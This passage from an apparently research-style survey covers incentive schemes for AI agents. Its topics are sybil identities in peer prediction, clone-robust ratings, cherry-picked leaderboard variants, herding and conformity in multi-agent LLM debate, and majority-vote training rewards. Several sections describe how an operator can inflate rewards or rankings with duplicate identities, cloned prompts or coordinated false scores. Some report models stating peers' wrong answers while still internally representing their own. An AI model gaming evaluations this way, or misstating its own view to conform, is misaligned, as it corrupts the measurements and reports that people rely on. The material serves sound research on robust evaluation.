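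With ten identities and nine rivals, half of each identity's peers are copies, so each identity earns 0.34. The operator earns 3.40 in total, almost nineteen times the reward for one honest agent. The rivals still earn 0.18 each, so the centre pays for the gain. The operator could earn 2.50 without reading any claims, by tossing one coin per claim and submitting the result from all ten identities. Reading the claims adds only 0.90, from matches with the honest rivals.

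Copies that answer separately, with some randomness, earn less than exact duplicates but more than independent agents, because their errors only partly overlap. The earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, where each agent received 0.37, is a case of such partial overlap.

### Paying in proportion to stake

One solution is to attach rewards to money instead of names. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008), had each forecaster stake an amount w on its forecast. In its basic form, their scheme gives a forecaster with score s a profit of

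w × (s − s̄),

where s̄ is the average of all the scores, weighted by stake. The profits and losses add up to zero.

Suppose the operator and nine rivals each stake 1, and the operator again has an advantage of 0.1. The weighted average is 0.01 above the rivals' score, so the operator earns 0.09. If the operator divides the same stake equally among ten identities, each earns 0.009 and the total is still 0.09. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) defines a scheme as sybilproof if identities with the same report can merge, split or transfer their stakes without changing anyone's expected profit. It also restates Lambert and colleagues' proof that, under a few other conditions, only schemes in this family are both truthful and sybilproof.

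The drawback is that an operator can now profit from staking more money as it once did from adding identities, while a well-informed agent with little money earns little. If the operator stakes 10 while each rival stakes 1, its profit rises to 0.47, close to the 0.50 that ten free identities earned under the competitive rule.

A participant can also profit without knowing anything about the event, if it knows or can guess what the others have reported. Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* that when forecasters disagree, a participant can guarantee a profit by reporting a forecast within a certain range. In the earlier rain example, two forecasters report 0.6 and 0.8. If a third enters with an equal stake and reports 0.7, it gains 0.0067 whether or not it rains.

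Stakes also don't fully protect peer prediction, because copies still match each other. If the centre weights both payments and peers by stake in the standard example, an agent with a stake of 1 among nine equal rivals earns 0.18. If the agent splits that stake among ten identities, the copies make up a small part of one another's peers, and its total rises to 0.209. Weighting by stake therefore cuts the gain from splitting from almost nineteenfold to 16%.

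### Paying for what a report adds

A centre can also discourage copying by paying for each report according to how much it improves the group's forecast. Suppose the centre starts with a 50% forecast for a claim in the standard example, updates it after each report and later learns the truth. The first honest report moves the forecast to 80% or 20%, which improves the expected quadratic score by 0.09. An independent agent who reports next adds another 0.042, while a copy of the first report adds nothing. If the centre mistakes the copy for independent evidence, it moves the forecast too far, to 94% or 6%, and the copy loses 0.02 on average.

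This works only if somebody eventually checks the answer, and it rewards early reports more than equally good later ones. The centre could remove the reward for speed by comparing the final forecast with and without each report. But two honest agents with the same information would then both get no reward, because either report could replace the other. A malicious rival could also cancel an agent's reward by copying the agent's report.

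Without an answer key, the centre would have to measure how much a report improves its prediction of another report, which might come from a copy of the same agent. Marginal payment therefore suits forecasting better than the unverifiable questions that peer prediction was designed for.

### Fees, owners and identity checks

A centre that pays per identity can try to deter extra identities by charging a fee for each one. In the competitive example, a second identity adds 0.08 to the operator's total, so a fee of at least 0.08 per identity would deter it. That fee would take most of the 0.10 that an honest operator with one identity earns. In peer prediction, a second identity adds 0.24, which is more than the whole reward of 0.18 for a single honest agent, so any fee high enough to deter the second identity would also drive out honest agents. A refundable deposit would be less of a burden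 on honest agents, but it is a weaker deterrent because the operator loses only the use of the money unless the centre can detect cheating.

The centre can instead shrink the total reward as more identities join. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) studies rewards that depend only on the number of identities. If the centre pays out a share n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of a pot and divides it equally among n identities, each new identity halves what every identity receives. A participant then earns no more with two identities than with one, and less with three. But with ten participants, the centre pays out only 2% of the pot.

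Grouping identities by owner has much smaller drawbacks if the centre knows who the owners are. In peer prediction, the centre can avoid scoring an owner's identities against each other and pay the owner the average of their scores, which brings the operator's total back to 0.18. Grouping by owner does not help when different owners run the same model, because the centre then also needs to know which agents share a base model. An operator who gains from counting as several agents has no reason to reveal which identities it owns or which model they run.

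Forecasting tournaments for AI agents set entry limits per owner. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, opened a bot tournament in January 2026 with a $58,000 prize pool and allowed each user one prize-eligible bot. Bot makers had to be willing to share their code or a description of it, and to let a staff member inspect the code. A 2024 Metaculus tournament allowed one bot per person or team, so that people working together could not enter one each. Metaculus's general contest rules disqualify anyone who enters more than once using multiple email addresses, identities or devices.

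Those rules suit a contest with a few prizes, because the organisers can concentrate their checks on the likely winners. A network that pays thousands of agents for every task can't narrow its checks this way. We also can't tell from the rules how often people try to break them, or how often the organisers catch those who do.

Full identity checks are the most complete remedy for sybils and often the most expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* explains that an authority must give each entity exactly one certificate, which in practice requires a manual or in-person process. The authority must also find and cancel lost and stolen certificates. Even then, an operator could pay other people to use their accounts, which would replace the sybil problem with collusion.

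### Duplicates in a ranking

Declared clones can distort a ranking even when nobody intends it. Elo ratings, which originated in chess, predict that player i beats player j with probability

1 / [1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)],

where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. The ratings come from results against everyone, so an agent looks stronger if the pool contains many copies of an opponent it beats. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, illustrated this with three agents that behave like rock, paper and scissors. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about 99% of the time. On average no agent is better than another. Adding one copy of C gives B a second easy win and A a second loss:

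| | A | B | C | Copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds of winning, three agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Average log-odds of winning, with the copy | −1.15 | +1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash average, with the copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the averages in the second row are used as ratings, they predict that B will beat A 91% of the time, but A almost always wins. Clones can also skew Elo predictions when there is no cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B and B beats C, and adding clones of B distorts the prediction for A against C. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight clones to a simulated group of eight agents and ran a range of ranking algorithms, and errors in ranking the original eight generally rose.

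Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights opponents by their importance in a game where two imaginary players each try to choose a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average. An agent's rating is its average result against that mix. In the three-agent cycle, each agent gets a weight of one third. Adding a copy of C splits C's third into two sixths, so the ratings don't change. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied a version of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, a human player tied for first with the best programs.

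With this method, a slight change in the results can shift all the weight to one agent, and the ratings depend on having a varied set of opponents and tasks. The original version also covers only two players with opposed interests. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends clone-invariance to games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. It rates each option by how much a player would lose by switching to it from an especially stable equilibrium. When this was applied to models' results on 18 kinds of task, four models with different strengths tied for first place, which may be a fair description but doesn't help someone who wants a single winner.

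Prompts in an evaluation can also be cloned. On an open leaderboard, anyone can submit many versions of a prompt that a favoured model handles well or a rival handles badly. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, with 17 models, 500 prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They added copies of prompts on which the top model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did poorly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 added prompts, but it stayed first under their equilibrium ratings even with 500 added.

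Exact copies are easy to handle because a program can find and merge them. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which studies training from human preferences, notes that merging doesn't work for near-copies, such as a response with one adjective replaced by a synonym. Liu and colleagues' guarantee also fails when prompts are similar rather than identical, although the rankings in their tests degraded gradually.

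Clone-invariance protects the ratings of other agents, but not prizes that depend on rank. Ten copies of the best model all receive the same top rating, so they can fill the first ten places. A contest that pays by place still needs a limit per owner.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also gain from multiple entries by keeping only the luckiest. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous models' answers to a prompt and turns their votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, plus another 16 in the leaderboard's image section. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

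If a developer submits several variants and their ratings contain random error, the highest rating will on average be above the expected rating of any one variant, even when the variants are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the highest rating among ten identical entries would on average be about 17 points too high, and among 27 entries about 22 points too high.

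Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Two versions of a larger Cohere model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of that difference may be genuine, and choosing the better version is normal development. The bias comes from publishing the same rating that was used to choose the version. Collecting new votes on the chosen version would remove the part of the difference due to luck.

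Private variants also bring their owner more data. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of user prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely resembles the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the added data helped little on other tasks.

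They recommended publishing every result permanently and limiting each developer to a disclosed number of private variants at a time, such as three. Publishing every result is meant to keep developers from reporting only their lucky scores, and the limit is meant to make access to data more equal. Both depend on knowing which variants belong to the same developer.

### When one operator supplies the reports

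An operator can also use multiple identities to change a score that other people rely on, and may need only a small share of the votes to do it. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) examined seven sets of pairwise comparisons and found that dropping, adding or reversing fewer than 1% of the comparisons could substantially change which models ranked at the top.

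*Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many evaluators run the same benchmark on a model and report its score. Each evaluator must deposit tokens, which makes extra identities costly, and must commit to a score before seeing the others. The system discards outlying reports, combines the rest and divides 100 tokens among the evaluators according to how close they came to the median, an arrangement similar to the fixed prize above. If ten evaluators report the same score, each gets 10 tokens. If one of them adds nine identities that also report that score, its operator gets about 53 tokens in total.

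To test the system's resistance to false reports, researchers took 100 reported scores for the model InternLM-3-8B on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and replaced between 10% and 50% of them with the same inflated score. The calculation was the same whether the false reports came from one operator or from separate colluders. Replacing 10% was enough to raise the model's combined score from 71.90 to 72.70, past a rival model at 72.46.

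When half the reports were false, the outlier filter kept all 50 false reports and only ten of the 50 honest ones, so false reports made up 83% of what remained. As the share of false reports grew, the score moved further from its original value while its confidence interval narrowed. The interval narrowed because identical reports have no scatter and the usual formula treats each one as separate evidence.

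## Herding: agents that see one another's answers

Agents with separate owners and independent signals can also submit identical reports if each one sees others' answers before giving its own. Nobody needs to plan this. A peer's answer is evidence, so copying it can be sensible for each agent. But an agent that copies adds no evidence of its own, so hundreds of reports can reflect only a handful of signals.

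### How a cascade starts

The theory dates from two papers published in 1992. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 diners choosing between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. The prior odds favour A very slightly, 51% to 49%. Each diner also has an equally reliable private signal, and 99 of the 100 signals favour B. If the one diner whose signal favours A arrives first, that diner goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so the second diner follows the prior and also goes to A. That choice gives no information to the third diner, who is then in the same position as the second. All 100 end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

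Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) introduced the term "informational cascade" in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when an agent's action no longer depends on its private signal. In their basic model, two answers are equally likely and agents choose in sequence, seeing all earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

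Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time, and that an agent with evenly balanced evidence follows its own signal. The first two agents then report their signals. If the two reports match, the third agent knows of two signals on one side and has at most one on the other, so it joins the first two whatever its own signal is. Every later agent does the same. If the first two reports differ, they cancel out and the third agent starts afresh. Two signals are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so the herd is wrong in 0.09/0.58 = 15.5% of cases. For signals of accuracy p, the figure is

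(1 − p)² / [p² + (1 − p)²].

At 70% accuracy, the probability that a cascade has begun is 58% after two agents and 98.7% after ten. The next table compares the herd's error rate with that of a majority vote among agents that answer separately.

| Who decides | Signals right 70% of the time | Signals right 80% of the time (standard example) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 30% | 20% |
| A herd, balanced agents follow their own signals | 15.5% | 5.9% |
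| A herd, balanced agents toss a coin | 24.7% | 14.3% |
| Majority of 5 independent agents | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| Majority of 25 independent agents | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |

A herd of a thousand agents is therefore about as reliable as a vote among five that could not see one another's answers. It is even less reliable under the coin-toss rule that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, because the second agent may have matched the first only because of a coin toss. The third agent cannot tell and joins them anyway.

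A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), shows that if everyone knows the first agent is slightly more accurate than the rest, the second defers to it at once, and the whole group relies on one signal. It also describes how overconfidence can help. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent that overrates its own signal reports it, while a more modest agent would toss a coin. If every agent in that position reported its own signal, the herd's error rate would fall from 24.7% to 15.5%. Even a long-standing cascade rests on so little evidence that one new public signal can overturn it.

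If each agent could see its predecessors' signals as well as their choices, later agents would almost always be right. Reporting probabilities can achieve the same thing. After two "true" signals, a third agent would report 93% if its own signal were "true" and 70% if it were "false", so the next agent could work out the signal from the report. If agents could only answer yes or no, the third agent would say yes in both cases, and the next agent couldn't tell which signal it had received.

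### How a reward for agreement changes the calculation

The agents in these models earn their reward by being right. If each instead earned 1 for matching the agent before it, the second agent would have no use for its own signal, since copying always matches. Every later agent would repeat the first report, and the herd would be wrong 30% of the time instead of 15.5%. Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule doesn't prevent this copying, because in the standard example an agent that copies its peer earns 0.5 per claim, the same as a sybil's exact duplicate.

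Most of the language models in the experiments below earned nothing for agreeing. Some were simply shown others' choices in the prompt, and some were instructed to reconsider their answers. The results show that models tend to herd even without a relative reward. Such a reward could strengthen this tendency, but the experiments don't measure by how much.

### Song recommendations in parallel worlds

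In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) with 168,480 agents drawn from 13 language models. They used 48 newly generated songs, which could not have been in any model's training data.

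Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents, who could not see earlier choices. Eight more worlds of 720 agents showed each song's running count of recommendations in a randomly ordered list (weak influence), and another eight showed the counts and sorted the list by them (strong influence). All counts began at zero, so any recommendations an agent saw came from earlier agents in the same world.

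Hashemi and colleagues measured how far a song's share of recommendations p moved from its share in the independent world, p₀, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p ln(p/p₀),

summed over the songs. It is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people had under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that reason at length before answering did better. The others diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, whereas Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

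A second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between worlds that started out the same. It was near zero when agents chose independently. When agents could see the counts, the non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, and the reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. Three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence, but all 13 models were less predictable than people under weak influence.

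Correlations show the effect of early choices most clearly. The table gives how well songs' shares under influence matched their shares in the independent world, and how well the first 30 agents' choices in each world predicted the other agents' choices.

| Population | Match with independent choices, weak / strong influence | First 30 against later agents, weak / strong influence |
|---|---|---|
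| People | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.93 |

With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, nearly all the later reports repeated earlier ones. The first 30 agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the remaining 690, while the songs' independent appeal had a correlation of only 0.118 with their final shares.

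People also corrected themselves over time. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices were closer to independent tastes in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Under weak influence, the average correlation with those tastes rose from 0.63 to 0.77. The models did not move consistently in either direction, and under strong influence their average change was close to zero. Longer runs might have shown some recovery.

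The comparison with people is rough, because the original participants listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics. People also tended to pick songs near the top of any list and most models did not, so part of the human herding under strong influence may have come from a habit of reading from the top. Comparisons between models are more reliable, since all 13 did the same task. Divergence under strong influence was lower for models with higher scores on a general benchmark (a rank correlation of −0.85), and Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one. They are less sure about harder tasks, or about agents that can argue with each other or gain from conforming.

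### Debate that aims at consensus

Developers use multi-agent debate to make models more accurate, usually on questions that, unlike the choice of a song, have a right answer. Unlike the adversarial debates described earlier, this kind has no opposing sides or judge, and the agents are supposed to end up agreeing.

The standard procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). In the first round, several copies of a model answer a question separately. In the second, each copy reads the others' answers and reasoning, then updates its own answer. This second step can repeat until the copies agree. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy gets a total of 225 gems and another gets 595, which is correct. After reading the second copy's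 working, the first corrects the number of rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. In the next round, it accepts 595.

Three copies of a ChatGPT model debating for two rounds got 81.8% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single copy. On school mathematics problems the figures were 85%, 81% and 77%, with margins of error of about four points. Du and colleagues also describe cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have done. They found the models rather "agreeable", and prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

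### How much of the gain is voting

A debate combines several attempts at a question with a conversation about them. To separate their effects, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. The averages below cover seven sets of questions, for debates in which every agent saw every other agent's answer.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
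|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Much of the gap for Qwen comes from one test, arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%, almost the reverse of what Du and colleagues had found with an older model. Without that test, Qwen averages about 73% with either method, while voting still leads by two and a half points for Llama. Debate seems to have added little to voting for these models and sometimes lowered scores.

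Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. In their model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks answers in proportion to those weights. After each round, it adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, itself included. Suppose five agents each put a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so that each is right 80% of the time. On average, four will give the right answer and one the wrong answer, which changes the weights to 8 and 2, still 80%. Any one round can move the group towards or away from the right answer, but the expected chance of being right stays the same, a property that makes the process a martingale.

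A majority vote benefits when agents answer separately. In the standard example, five agents are each right 80% of the time, and when they answer separately, their majority is right 94% of the time. If conversation made them unanimous without changing their average accuracy, the majority would be right only 80% of the time. A reward for agreement would still be higher for the unanimous group.

The model only counts peers' answers, so it cannot show what a good argument adds. Choi and colleagues improved debates by giving correct answers more influence than incorrect ones during the updates, but that requires a way to tell which answers are correct. The type of question may also matter. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that consensus procedures did 2.8% better on knowledge tasks, while voting did 13.2% better on reasoning tasks.

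### Why agents change their answers

An agent that switches to its peers' answer may have learned something from them, or it may have switched for unrelated reasons. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth. Each copy then answered those questions again under three conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

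Agents changed 37% of their 5,200 individual answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% when they saw peers' answers, and 51% when they also saw peers' reasoning. Most of the changes that researchers would ordinarily attribute to peer pressure might therefore have happened anyway. Of the answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, they switched 29% to a peer's answer when they saw peers' answers without the reasoning. Hao and colleagues count these 960 switches as conformity. The agent went from wrong to right in 349 of them, from right to wrong in 295, and from one wrong answer to another in 316.

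Conformity of this kind isn't simply harmful. Where a right answer was available among the peers, agents were more likely to adopt it than to abandon a right answer of their own, by about nine percentage points after an adjustment for how many peers supported each side. But numbers had a strong influence. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right:

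| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One of four | 14.0% |
| Two of four | 61.2% |
| Three of four | 89.2% |

An agent that adopts the larger side's answer doesn't change the result of a majority vote, which may be why exchanging full reasoning did not make the group more accurate. Individual accuracy on the disputed questions was 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and 45.9% when they read peers' reasoning, but majority votes over all 4,900 questions were right 77.35% of the time in both conditions. The exchange turned 107 wrong majorities right and 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. The result covers only identical copies and a single round. How often agents change their answers also varies widely between models. When reconsidering alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

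### Agents that yield and still represent their first answer

When an agent does give way, its statement may change more than its internal state. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with questions that need an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The model answered once alone, then again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing, to check whether "Spain" was among the top 100.

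The table gives results for four open-weight models. Each reading is the rate at which the lens found the original middle step, minus the rate at which it found an unrelated step, so zero means no trace of the original.

| Model | Gave in to three peers | Reading when it gave in | Reading when it gave in and could not see its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
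| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The models that answered "Rome" often still represented Spain internally. The largest reading rests on only about 50 cases, because Qwen3.5-4B seldom adopted the other agents' answer. Ni and Zou caution that a represented premise is not a belief, since a model may routinely work out "Spain" from the question while it prepares to repeat the others' answer. In exploratory tests, strengthening this internal representation restored the original answer in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma.

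A relative reward does not distinguish agents that were persuaded from agents that merely went along, because both make the same statement. The stated consensus can therefore overstate how much the agents agree.

### How much a unanimous answer is worth

When separate attempts at a question all give the same answer, that answer is more likely to be right, so a clinic could use unanimity to decide which of a model's answers a doctor should check. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) measures how consultation between copies of a model affects this signal. Three copies, each in the role of a different medical specialist, analysed a question and voted. Each then read a short report combining the three analyses and voted again. The questions came from the US medical licensing examination and from a Vietnamese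 set.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how well agreement among agents identified wrong answers, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. Votes scored 62 to 69 before the agents consulted one another and 54 to 57 afterwards. Agents were unanimous more often after consulting, but their unanimity was weaker evidence that they were right. On the US questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time if the agents had been unanimous from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had begun with a two-to-one split, a difference that can't be seen from the final vote alone.

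Most of the damage came from lone dissenters giving up correct answers. When one agent had the right answer and the other two shared a wrong one, the dissenter switched to the wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases. On the US questions, a plain vote among five samples of one model was more accurate than consultation for all three models tested, by 1 to 4 percentage points.

A consensus can also magnify a slight preference that all the agents share from the start. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, borrows a formula from the physics of magnets. For two options, let m be the share of agents that choose the first minus the share that choose the second. In the next round it becomes

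tanh[(Jm + h)/T],

where J is the strength of conformity, h is each agent's initial bias and T is the randomness of its choices. In a large group, a small bias takes over once J exceeds T. Suppose that J = 1 and h = 0.05. At T = 2, an agent with no peers would choose the favoured option 51% of the time, and a group settles at 52.5%. At T = 0.5, the agent alone would choose it 55% of the time, but the group climbs to 98%.

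Okawa tested the idea on ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that discussed investments over seven rounds, and on panels of models that judged pairs of answers. When the randomness setting was low, the investors converged on US shares within a round or two, and a panel of GPT-3.5 copies converged on answers written by GPT-3.5. Performance fell in both tasks. Higher randomness made the groups more resistant to converging. In groups of this size the change is gradual, without the sharp threshold that the formula predicts for very large groups.

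### Sealed first answers

The best-supported remedy is to collect every agent's answer before it sees anyone else's. Banerjee's model explains why a group might accept isolation even though some members do worse. Suppose 100 agents have signals that are right 70% of the time. If they all see the earlier answers, and follow their own signals when the evidence is balanced, about 16% of their answers are wrong on average. If the first 25 answer in isolation and the others follow the majority of those 25, the isolated agents are wrong 30% of the time and the rest less than 2%, for an average of about 9%. Before anyone knows who will go first, all 100 would prefer the second arrangement.

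In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the agents had already cast sealed votes, so the system only needed to keep them. If it used these votes to pick the least reliable fifth of Qwen3-32B's answers on the US questions and send them to a doctor, 10.2% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 15.5% if it used the votes from after the consultation. Skipping the consultation whenever the sealed votes were unanimous kept accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the full procedure and cut model calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

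A sealed answer can also help the agent that gave it resist its peers. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's own first answer from it, it gave in to its peers in 89% of cases, up from 8%. A scheme that lets agents talk should therefore keep each agent's first answer visible to it, and reward that answer rather than the revised one. These measures don't help against errors that agents share without any contact, since sealed answers will contain those too.

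### Hiding counts and names

Where agents have to work in sequence, a scheme can at least hide how popular each answer is. Hiding it completely, as in Hashemi and colleagues' independent worlds, brought unpredictability down almost to zero. Showing counts without sorting the list by them reduced divergence in 12 of the 13 models, but the average was still about nine times the human level. Letting each agent assess 12 songs instead of four also weakened the herding without removing it.

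The case for hiding names is weaker. Hashemi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Soffer and colleagues in which models' conformity depended on their peers' group, so anonymity should remove one source of influence. But in Ni and Zou's transcript, the peers were introduced only as AI agents, with no reputation to defer to, and Llama still gave in to them 90% of the time. The number of peers on each side appears to matter more, and anonymity doesn't hide it.

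### Mixing models

Okawa found that mixed groups reached a biased consensus less readily than uniform ones. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical panels, however, agreement was no longer informative after the agents consulted one another, even when all three were different models.

Mixing strong and weak models adds another difficulty. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 24 agents played a game with meaningless five-letter labels. In each step, one randomly chosen agent said a label and another added it to its memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. A third of the agents used a large model, a third a medium one and a third a small one, all from the same family. Each model had a different label, which filled its agents' memories at the start. The prompt mentioned no reward or goal of agreement.

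The groups converged anyway, and in all seven families they settled most often on the strongest model's label, although no label was better than another. With only two models, the groups chose the stronger one's label 67% to 83% of the time. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the groups chose the three models' labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to an even split. A mixed group that talks may therefore repeat its strongest member's answer. This is useful when that answer is right, but the group's 24 votes then represent only one opinion.

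### Appointing a dissenter

Telling one agent to report its own signal regardless of the others' answers is more useful than telling it to disagree. In a cascade, an agent that always contradicts the majority is no more informative than one that always follows it, because neither report depends on the agent's signal. An agent that reports independently will often agree with the others. Banerjee's diners would have ended up at the better restaurant if the second diner had followed their own signal.

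Tests with language models suggest that a single dissenting peer has a modest effect. In Hao and colleagues' controlled test, changing one of four wrong peers to a right one raised the agent's accuracy from 5.6% to only 14.0%. In the medical panels, lone dissenters mostly abandoned their answers.

Making every agent more stubborn also makes agents ignore good corrections. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that discouraged agents from adopting peers' answers, whether or not those answers were right. It suppressed both good and bad changes and did not detectably improve accuracy. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in which remedies for conformity that made models better at resisting wrong peers generally made them less open to right ones. Reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out step by step, but the trade-off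 remained on tests of difficult science and factual recall.

A dissenter would earn less than the others under a reward for agreement. Suppose that in the standard example eight agents copy the first agent's report and a tenth reports its own signal. Under a reward for plain agreement with a random peer, the tenth agent earns 0.68 on average and each of the others about 0.96.

The only agent after the first to add any evidence therefore earns the least. To get independent answers, a scheme has to reward them by some other rule or hide each agent's answer from the others so that they can't copy it.

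## Majority agreement as a training reward

A model can answer the same question many times without seeing its other answers, so no answer is copied from another. A developer can therefore treat the most common answer as correct and train the model to give it. In several experiments this raised accuracy about as much as training on known answers did, but in others the model ended up giving the same answer to every question.

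### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the questions of the test itself, without the answers, and called the method test-time reinforcement learning. For each question:

1. The model generates 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one and takes the most common result as the label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.
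4. GRPO updates the model, and the updated model votes in the next round.

The table gives the average accuracy of single answers before and after training. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
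| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Some of the improvement may have come from shorter answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels and 36.3% on the middle one, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score. Training raised its score on the easiest level to 71.2% and cut its average answer there from 2,339 tokens (pieces of words) to 624. Many of the original answers may have been cut off at the 3,072-token limit.

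### One update, step by step

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, and nine samples give one answer while seven give another. The nine earn 1 and the seven earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.496. GRPO gives each majority answer an advantage of (1 − 0.5625)/0.496 = +0.88 and each minority answer −0.5625/0.496 = −1.13. The update makes the majority answer more likely and the minority answer less likely.

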